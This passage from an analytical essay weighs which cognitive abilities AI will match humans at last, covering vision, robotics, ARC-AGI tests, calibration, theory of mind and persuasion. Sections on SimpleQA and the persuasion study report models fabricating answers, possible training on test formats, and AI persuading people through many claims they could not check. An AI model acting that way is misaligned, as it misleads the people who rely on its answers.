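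His conclusion that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence could also be true but have little bearing on current systems, because many of them train on images too. The more interesting part of his argument is about how a machine should learn from video. A language model can assign a probability to each of the about 100,000 possible next tokens, but a model can't do the same for video because there are far too many possible next frames.

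Suppose someone pushes a full bottle that is equally likely to fall left or right, and one pixel in the next video frame will be 0 if it falls left and 1 if it falls right. Always guessing 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always guessing 0. Training therefore favours the middle value, and the predicted frame shows a grey smear instead of a bottle. LeCun explains in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that video generators avoid the smear by inventing plausible details, but he thinks this is a poor way to understand the world.

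LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One part of the system turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers, and another part predicts the list for the next stretch. If the list records that the bottle has fallen but leaves out the direction, the prediction can be right every time. A system that produced the same list for every video would also predict perfectly but learn nothing, so training needs an extra rule to keep the lists different.

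LeCun says AMI Labs' JEPA models can already spot physically impossible events in video. He has a financial interest in this method, since the company has raised more than $1 billion to develop it.

### Tests of space and physics

Two tests of spatial reasoning, MindCube and Apple's SPACE, show roughly how fast models were improving up to 2025. In MindCube, a model has to work out from a few photographs how a scene would look from elsewhere, including the parts that are out of sight. The model scores come from Khoja and Hiscott, and the last column shows how much of GPT-4o's shortfall GPT-5 made up.

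| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | People | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE (part of the test) | 43.8% | 70.8% | 88.9% | 60% |
| MindCube | 38.8% | 59.7% | about 95% | 37% |

The human figure for MindCube comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and covers only a subset of the questions, so the 37% is approximate. If models had kept gaining the same number of points a month, they would have reached the human average on SPACE around mid-2026 and on MindCube in autumn 2027. Two models are very little to base a trend on, and there seem to be no published SPACE results for 2026 models to check it against.

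Progress on intuitive physics was much less visible. In IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, models watch videos and judge whether the events are physically plausible. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to produce large improvements, because general progress tends to raise scores on many tests at once. LeCun thinks more fundamental advances may be necessary. New IntPhys 2 scores would help settle this, but they seem to be missing too.

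The closest thing to an update is *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), which uses videos and human answers from Physion, an older test in which viewers predict whether two objects will touch. Its title indicates that models judge physical events about as accurately as people but in a different way. This suggests that models can do at least some physical prediction. It doesn't settle whether they understand physics, because a strategy that works on one set of videos may fail on another.

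How far behind models appear also depends heavily on the test. A results table on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, shows the small open model Qwen3-8B trailing people by 17 percentage points on CoreCognition, a test of basic concepts that children acquire early. It trails them by 66 points on MMSI, which requires relating several images of a scene to one another. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* describes a test of mentally rotating and folding objects on which people score about 82% and models far less. Its model scores come from the paper that introduced the test, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems of late 2026 perform.

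Newer models do well on some practical vision tasks. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 89.4% over five tasks in Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026), and ranked first for counting, reading text in images and reasoning. A year and a half earlier, *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) had found that models were worse than people at tasks including counting. It's unclear whether models have since caught up at counting, because the two tests are different and Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, ranks models against one another without a human score. On BabyVision, a set of visual tasks modelled on those of early childhood, the best score listed on LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page is 68.5%, but the page covers only four models.

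### Reasoning failures that may be failures of sight

Weak vision can also make a model look bad at reasoning. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test, the test-taker sees a grid of figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when they received the images. When they received written descriptions of the same puzzles instead, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The logic of each puzzle hadn't changed, so Khoja and Hiscott blame perception for the lower scores on images.

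A written description probably helps mainly by saving the model from having to look, but it also leaves out details the writer judged irrelevant. Someone who writes "two black circles and a white square" has already decided that colour and shape matter and that line thickness doesn't, and deciding what matters is a large part of solving the puzzle. The 15 to 40 points therefore include some help with reasoning as well as with seeing. Giving models a description of every visible detail, relevant or not, would separate the two better.

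Khoja and Hiscott's other example comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. When an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, the models' scores fell sharply. A person would hardly notice the change, but models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, so enlarging a grid makes the text much longer and spreads each shape over more lines. For example, replacing every cell of a 10 by 10 grid with a 3 by 3 block of the same colour turns 100 cells into 900. The failure seems to be one of perception in a broad sense, since the model has trouble picking out the objects. It isn't necessarily a failure of vision, and a better image system might not fix it.

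*VRIQ* (2026), a test of abstract visual reasoning, supports the general diagnosis. It found that models were unreliable even with tools for working with images, and attributed this mostly to limits in perception.

These results support the case that physical abilities come last, because some failures that had been counted as reasoning failures turn out to be vision failures. They may also make vision look easier to fix. If a model can already solve the puzzle once it knows what is in the picture, better image processing could improve two abilities at once.

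### Robots and cars

Moravec expected capable robots much sooner and seems to have underestimated the paradox named after him. In his 1990s essay *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, with the first arriving between 2000 and 2010. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots in 2026 still struggled in unstructured environments, places not arranged for them, such as a family kitchen.

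Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them on demonstrations, often by having a person steer the robot remotely. LeCun said in 2026 that this approach had basically failed, according to *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, an article from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. He complained that every new task needs a large new set of demonstrations, whereas a language model can reuse what it learned from text for thousands of purposes.

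The same article cites VLATest, a study of seven of these models, in which changing the lighting or camera angle could greatly reduce the success rate. It also cites research in which such models largely ignored the written instruction and relied on what the camera showed. A robot that fails at a familiar task when the lighting changes is a long way from coping with an unfamiliar kitchen. But "failed" may be too strong, because VLATest dates from 2025 and LeCun is selling a competing method.

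The evidence for his own method is promising but small in scale. LeWorldModel, a JEPA system from March 2026 with only 15 million weights, succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such as Push-T, in which a simulated pusher slides a T-shaped block into position. It planned up to about 50 times faster than existing methods. Sliding a block is a sensible first test, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the system could load a dishwasher.

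Self-driving cars are the best evidence against the view that the physical world comes last. The AI Index describes them as a notable exception to robots' difficulties, with mass deployment and promising early safety records, and Narayanan says they are already much safer than human drivers. LeCun uses driving to support that view, because no car has reached level five, the ability to drive anywhere a person could, although a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice.

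These claims are compatible. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Its cars now drive well in the places they serve, but they needed vastly more practice than a teenager does. Part of the physical case therefore resembles the argument about learning from experience. A robot that needs new demonstrations for every chore is much like Patel's transcript editor, which could do a passable job but never got better at it.

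LeCun would presumably answer that the teenager learns quickly because they spent 16 years seeing and moving before the first lesson. If so, a robot with a good world model should be able to learn an unfamiliar chore in a handful of attempts. Checking whether it can would test his theory much better than checking whether a model can spot impossible events in videos.

### Whether movement counts as cognition

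Slow progress in robotics is evidence about which cognitive ability AI will match last only if controlling a body is a cognitive ability. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as equipment the mind uses and don't count it as one. This view has some merit, since a person who loses the use of their hands doesn't become less intelligent, and a robot with a broken motor might have nothing wrong with its software.

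But remote control can separate the quality of a robot's equipment from how well it is controlled. If a person can fold a shirt by steering a robot arm from another room, the arm is good enough. If a model then fails with the same arm and cameras, it is failing at perception, planning or control, all of which a human brain handles. Moravec's argument was about this kind of control, and wanting to exclude actuators and sensors is a weak reason to exclude control too.

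Burnell and colleagues count motor control as a form of generation, and they treat carrying out an action as at least partly separate from deciding which action to take. A robot has failed at generation if it reaches for the right cup and drops it, but some other ability is probably at fault if it carefully picks up the wrong one.

Even so, a system might pass their test even if it can't pick up an object. They don't specify how to combine the scores within a faculty, and the simplest method they mention is to aggregate the results of its tasks. Suppose the median adult scores 50 on each of four parts of generation: writing, speech, computer control and motor control. A system that scores 90 on the first three and zero on motor control would average 67.5, well above the median adult's 50.

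Whether seeing and acting in the physical world comes last therefore depends on the scoring rules as well as on how well robots perform. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, the case rests mainly on vision, which was already improving when memory storage was not. If motor control had to reach the human median by itself, it would be a strong candidate for last place, because robots still struggle in an ordinary kitchen.

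## The case that mastering unfamiliar tasks comes last

Many robots fail in an unfamiliar kitchen because nobody trained them in it. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, sees this as the general problem with AI: machines become very good at whatever their developers prepare them for, while people can master tasks nobody has prepared them for.

The ability to master unfamiliar tasks overlaps with continual learning, but a person could have one without the other. *PotARCin* (2026), a test that builds on Chollet's puzzles, uses "skill acquisition" to mean working out a rule within one puzzle, whether or not the solver remembers it afterwards. Someone with severe amnesia could be good at that. GPT-5 was not good at it and lost points for both induction and adaptation.

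### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that could have been used to learn something else. A chess program may owe its skill to rules its programmers wrote, or to millions of practice games. Chollet says that unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data lets a developer give a system any level of skill at a task, and the system may be no better at anything else.

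Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition takes into account the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has seen before, the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. Suppose two systems play a new card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by his definition the faster learner is far more intelligent, provided that neither began with built-in knowledge of card games.

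The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the ARC-AGI tests, applies this argument to current systems in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The paper says that reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers, and that companies will pay for both where the returns justify the cost. If so, AI will gain one skill after another as companies pay for them, and the ability to handle tasks without such preparation will come last. The paper also claims that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field, which seems overstated, since a chess master reasons much better about chess than about bridge.

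*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. That dispute matters less here, because people can master unfamiliar tasks whether or not that ability counts as intelligence.

### A grid puzzle, step by step

Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles, each with a few examples of an input grid and the correct output. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, describes a puzzle in which red lines serve as mirrors and the solver has to draw diamond shapes symmetrically around them. The invented puzzle below is simpler.

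| Grid | Shapes in the input, from left to right | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red, 2 cells; blue, 3 cells | The blue shape alone |
| Example 2 | Green, 4 cells; blue, 1 cell | The green shape alone |
| Example 3 | Red, 2 cells; green, 5 cells; blue, 3 cells | The green shape alone |
| Test | Yellow, 6 cells; red, 4 cells; green, 1 cell | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "keep the blue shape", "keep the shape on the right", "erase the smallest shape" or "keep the largest shape". The second example rules out the first two. The third rules out erasing the smallest shape, because that would leave two shapes. "Keep the largest shape" fits all three examples and gives the yellow shape as the answer. But "keep green if there is any, otherwise keep blue" also fits all three, and it gives the single green cell. A person will probably choose the size rule because it is simpler.

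The solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right. The puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. They avoid language and cultural symbols. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles should not help.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that this is a very specific kind of problem, in which one answer is correct and the solver must find the simplest rule. In the invented puzzle, the colour rule fits all the evidence and is wrong only because a shorter rule exists. Unfamiliar tasks at work rarely have one correct answer that follows from the simplest rule. Chollet himself wrote in 2024 that ARC-AGI was not an "acid test for AGI".

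### From grids to games

Systems scored about 20% or less on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, when methods that do much more computing on each puzzle raised scores. Those results also exposed a weakness in the test. Most of its puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, so a program with enough computing power could try large numbers of possible rules.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Its rules can also vary with context. A harder version of the invented puzzle might require the solver to keep the largest shape, turn it once for every hole, and then colour it to match the border unless the border is black. People take about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

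ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't given instructions or a goal. In one game, a container rotates and pours paint, and a picture is shown in the corner of the screen. The player has to discover what each key does and that the aim is to reproduce the picture. Early levels are easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

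The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Each level's score depends on the square of the ratio between the baseline's actions and the system's, so extra actions lower it sharply. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns at most 115%. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. A system that matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last therefore finishes four of the five levels but scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 32%.

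ARC Prize doesn't count thinking as an action. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, while a person exploring a new game will often press a key to see what happens. This difference may explain part of any advantage models have in action counts.

### The people behind "100%"

The foundation's claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tested each game finished it without help or practice. The testers were members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, and the foundation rejected any game that fewer than two of them finished. Six or more finished many of the games. The baseline for each level is the upper-median action count among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. A typical member of the public would probably score well below 100%.

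The same is true of the older tests. Vahdati and colleagues report that panels of people solved all of ARC-AGI-2, but the average person scored 60%. On ARC-AGI-1, an average worker recruited online solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with the median adult, and by that standard machines had surpassed people on both grid tests by early 2026.

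The choice of human baseline also affected the first ARC-AGI-3 results. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. In April the foundation revised the scoring, and Claude Opus 4.6 moved into first place, rising from 0.25% to 0.50%. Even a system that finished only the first level of every five-level game would have scored 6.7% if it had matched the baseline's efficiency.

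### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

In May 2025, leading models scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of that year's competition, which limits entrants' computing power, reached 24% with heavy use of artificially generated training puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had a verified score of 92.5%.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives two scores for the model because the foundation ran it in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the AI company's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense older material.

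| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

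The November figures for the Standard harness are less certain than the rest. They come from a short news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), while ARC Prize's own results table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness.

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. On average it took 51.7% fewer, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. So the best systems no longer trail people at exploring small, self-contained games and working out their rules, at least when the systems can retain their own reasoning.

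### Does the harness or the model deserve the credit?

The foundation originally said its official leaderboard would use no harness, because a truly general system shouldn't need outside help. It had seen that such help could be misleading. With a harness that researchers built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

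OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6's poor result to a different problem, a setup that discarded the model's reasoning after every move. No leading model had got past the first level of the paint-pouring game in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

This casts some doubt on an earlier diagnosis. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, published before OpenAI's complaint. In the same paint game, Opus had learned by its fourth move that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth that another pours the paint, but it never combined the two facts. ARC Prize treated this as a failure to form an overall model of the game, but a player that forgets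 its reasoning after each move might fail similarly. Forgetting is less likely to explain another common error, in which models mistook new games for familiar ones such as Breakout and pursued the wrong goal.

Chollet accepts part of OpenAI's complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allows general settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. He concedes that this makes comparisons between companies less equal.

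The Standard score is better for comparing models with one another, but the Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. A memory feature that contains no hints about the games is also a different kind of help from a strategy that a researcher wrote for those games. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, one of the winning teams in the first stage of its 2026 competition, found that hand-made tools hurt its system's performance.

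The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 had similar memory settings and scored only 38.3%, probably on the public games, which are easier. Most of the gap between that score and 99.9% must be due to the newer model.

### The composition gap

Vahdati and colleagues make a stronger case for a remaining human advantage, but most of their data predate the mid-2026 scores. They found that systems of every type scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, often by a factor of two or three, and concluded that machines fundamentally struggle to combine rules.

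Longer puzzles would lower scores even without such a difficulty. If each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were like five ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a row, a model that solved 93% of ARC-AGI-1 would solve 0.93⁵, or about 70%, of ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The table applies the same calculation to later models in ARC Prize's results.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Prediction for five in a row |
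|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | 22% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 49.3% | 43% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 60.4% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 75% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 93% |

The fit is rough, since five is just the number that fits Opus 4.6, and Kimi K3 falls well short of its predicted score. But most of the drop seems to come from small error rates accumulating over more steps, and it nearly disappears as errors become rare.

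Models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles still score differently on ARC-AGI-3's games. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that difference may come from its harness. Still, a model that is good at working out a rule from examples evidently isn't necessarily good at finding the examples itself.

### Cost and practice

Machines remain expensive at these tasks. Astra's 99.9% result cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. A person finishes most of the games in a few minutes and should need no more than about 20. Even at $60 an hour, 20 minutes of a person's time costs $20, so Astra was about 17 times as expensive. More reasoning can lower the cost, because a model that reasons more makes fewer moves. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting and $48,000 at its medium setting.

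Prices are a poor reason to expect AI to match this ability last, because they fall so quickly. Vahdati and colleagues found that the cost of a strong score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from $4,500 a puzzle to $12 in a year, although they attribute much of the drop to running fewer attempts in parallel. They also took the competition's 24% score as a sign that systems with limited computing power could not keep up on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, according to Faisal, the winning entry had reached 91.25%.

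The amount of practice is harder to dismiss. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a game but not its earlier training, while Chollet's definition includes both. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The model would then need few actions on a new puzzle because it had already practised on similar ones.

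The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the grid tests, by accident or on purpose. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in the grid by the colours ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

There are similar doubts about the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributed the model's score to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. A model that had practised on the genre would be expected to show this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that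 Anthropic trained Opus 5 that way. This evidence also concerns Opus 5, not the models that later reached 99% or more.

People also bring experience, and some of the San Francisco volunteers had presumably played hundreds of video games. A fair test of Chollet's claim would need tasks in a format new to both the models and the people. ARC Prize tried to provide this by making its private games unlike the public ones, but both sets share the same basic format, and the foundation can't see what companies train on.

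Chollet's argument is therefore stronger for unfamiliar fields than for unfamiliar games. ARC Prize itself says that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because the test covers only closed environments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on real tasks from Epoch AI, neither model met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Those tasks require much besides quick learning, so the models may have failed for other reasons. But their failure does mean that being able to master a new game in a few dozen moves is not enough to do a new job.

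The foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, according to Faisal, with tasks that require new ideas. That would change the comparison with people, because ARC Prize kept a game only if untrained members of the public could finish it, but most adults rarely invent anything new. A machine could fail a test of invention and still match the typical adult at mastering unfamiliar tasks.

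## The case that self-monitoring and social understanding come last

When models mistook new ARC-AGI-3 games for familiar ones such as Breakout, they pursued the wrong goal. A person who guessed wrong in the same way and kept failing to make progress would soon suspect that they had misunderstood the game. Forming that suspicion and acting on it is part of metacognition, which some researchers think is among the things machines do worst.

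Burnell and colleagues describe metacognition as knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. One way to test it is to let the test-taker bet on each of their answers to general-knowledge questions. A game whose goal changes halfway through is a suitable test of executive functions (planning, inhibition and switching), because the player has to drop a plan that was working.

Social cognition combines reading faces and tones of voice, social skills such as negotiation, and theory of mind, which is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel. Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief story. For example, Maya leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and her brother moves them to a coat pocket. The test-taker has to say where Maya will look first. To answer "in the drawer", the test-taker has to keep what Maya believes separate from what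 is true.

### Why self-monitoring might come late

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI systems "particularly struggle with metacognition". Their reasons for thinking it difficult are the best basis for the view that machines will match it last, though they don't make that claim or rank human abilities.

They start with problems that nobody can solve by calculation, for example because the possible outcomes can't be listed or the values at stake can't be compared. People handle these problems with rules of thumb and stories about what might happen, but these often conflict. In one example, a world-class cardiologist called Daphne consults a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. "Trust your own judgment" and "trust whoever knows most" are both sensible rules, but she can't choose between them using her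 knowledge of cardiology and has to recognise what she doesn't know.

Johnson and colleagues think this is hard to train because developers usually reward a model's output, not the reasoning behind it. If a model in Daphne's position guessed the right diagnosis without asking anyone, training would reward it for the guess and, in effect, for not asking. They suggest training models first to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act accordingly.

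They also blame the design of language models, which produce one token at a time without an explicit plan. This part of the argument is less convincing now, because models have become better at checking themselves since the paper was last revised in May 2025. According to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a developer's account of building tests for AI, Claude Code now often makes a claim, stops to look for evidence and then corrects itself. The developer still finds it worrying that the unsupported claim comes first.

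The case for social understanding partly extends this one. Johnson and colleagues point out that people who cooperate have to work out what others want and whom to believe, and that they need metacognition when the clues conflict. An AI system might also overestimate what people can do, or lack the shared emotions that help people trust one another. But neither Johnson and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues predict that machines will match human social understanding last.

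### Whether models know when they are wrong

A test-taker is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at other confidence levels. Suppose a model answers half the questions on a test with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and answers the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 10 points.

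A low calibration error doesn't prove much by itself. A model that gave 65% confidence on each of 100 questions and got 65 right would have an error of zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't indicate which 35 answers were wrong. The scores from the model with the 10-point error at least indicate which half of its answers is more reliable.

A model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to what it does next. The developer therefore suggests inferring confidence from bets. If a right answer wins £1, a wrong one loses £3 and declining to answer costs nothing, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A model that reports 90% confidence and then declines isn't acting on that confidence, assuming it is trying to maximise its winnings.

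*Prajna-Bench* (2026), a metacognition test that an entrant built for DeepMind's competition, tested seven models on 100 items each in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 and GPT-5.4 second with 0.53. Both claimed maximum confidence 0% of the time, compared with 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemma-3-27B did so only 5% of the time and still came last with 0.30, so avoiding claims of certainty is evidently not enough to score well. The ranking has no human score, so we can't tell whether 0.58 is far below an ordinary adult's score or about the same.

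Models can be compared with people on abstention, which means declining to answer when unsure. Khoja and Hiscott report results from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of very specific factual questions, which models answer without the internet. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of them. Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often, though still somewhat more often than people. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that ordinary engineering can fix the problem, which seems reasonable because Anthropic's models were already close to the human rate in 2025.

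A low rate of invention can be misleading too, because a model that declined every question would never make anything up. Which model scores higher can also depend on how the test treats wrong answers. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. One declines the rest, while the other guesses and gets five more right and 35 wrong. If the test counts only right answers, the guesser wins by 65 to 60. If it also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the guesser loses by 30 to 60. A developer who trains models to do well on the first kind of test teaches them to guess rather than decline, so some hallucination may come from how people have scored models and not from a deep inability to recognise ignorance.

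### False beliefs in new wording

Theory-of-mind tests have a different weakness, which is that their false-belief stories appear in the textbooks and research papers that models learn from. Johnson and colleagues say that anyone who borrows tasks from psychology should change the content but keep the structure.

Changing the names and objects would catch a model that had memorised a particular story, but it might miss one that had learned a shortcut. In the usual version of the story, the right answer is where the object was at the start, so a model that always names that place will still pass.

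A better check is to change the story so that the correct answer changes. If Maya's brother texts her that he has moved the keys, she will look in the coat pocket. A model that relied on the shortcut would get every standard story right but every changed one wrong, while a person who followed the story would do well on both. High scores on the standard stories are therefore weak evidence of theory of mind unless the model also does well on the changed ones. People should take the changed versions too, because some will misread a story that begins in a familiar way.

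### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were good at changing people's minds, which one might not expect if they understood people badly. It reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among listeners who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

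| Persuaders | Shift towards the proposal (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the human persuaders beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

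In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on listeners' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

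### How persuasion and understanding come apart

The AI's lead seems to have come mainly from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut the checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

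Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, but the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their suspicion that their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false.

Someone could persuade this way without understanding the listener. Suppose there are 100 possible arguments for a policy, and any of three would change a particular listener's mind. A persuader who picks 12 at random has a 32% chance of including at least one of the three, and picking 37 raises that chance to 75%. A persuader who understood the listener perfectly would need only one argument. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people, but their data can't distinguish it from other explanations, such as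 listeners taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade by providing information, because earlier experiments had found that this worked best, so some of the knowledge of what persuades people came from the prompt. People can also understand someone without being able to persuade them. For example, a woman may know exactly why her husband won't see a doctor and still fail to get him to go.

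None of this proves that the AI systems lacked understanding. Listeners in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although people can feel understood without being understood. The coached debaters, on the other hand, made only about four or five checkable claims per conversation but were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. This may be because they chose better arguments for each listener, but after adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between people and AI.

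A direct test would be to ask each persuader, partway through the conversation, to name the listener's main reason for disagreeing, and compare the answer with the listener's own. It would also help to test pairs who know each other, because the persuaders and listeners were strangers, and an AI's advantage over a stranger may not hold over a friend or a family doctor.

### Hard for machines, or poorly measured?

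The persuasion study has unusually many human comparisons. Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition had "large coverage gaps". They added that many of the good existing tests are public, so models may have seen the answers.

DeepMind's competition for new tests ran on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and entrants could try their tests on leading models. Burnell and Kelly offered two prizes of $10,000 for each of the five abilities the competition covered, and four grand prizes of $25,000. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, an account by one entrant, says the competition was based on a worry that general benchmarks can't separate reasoning from recall.

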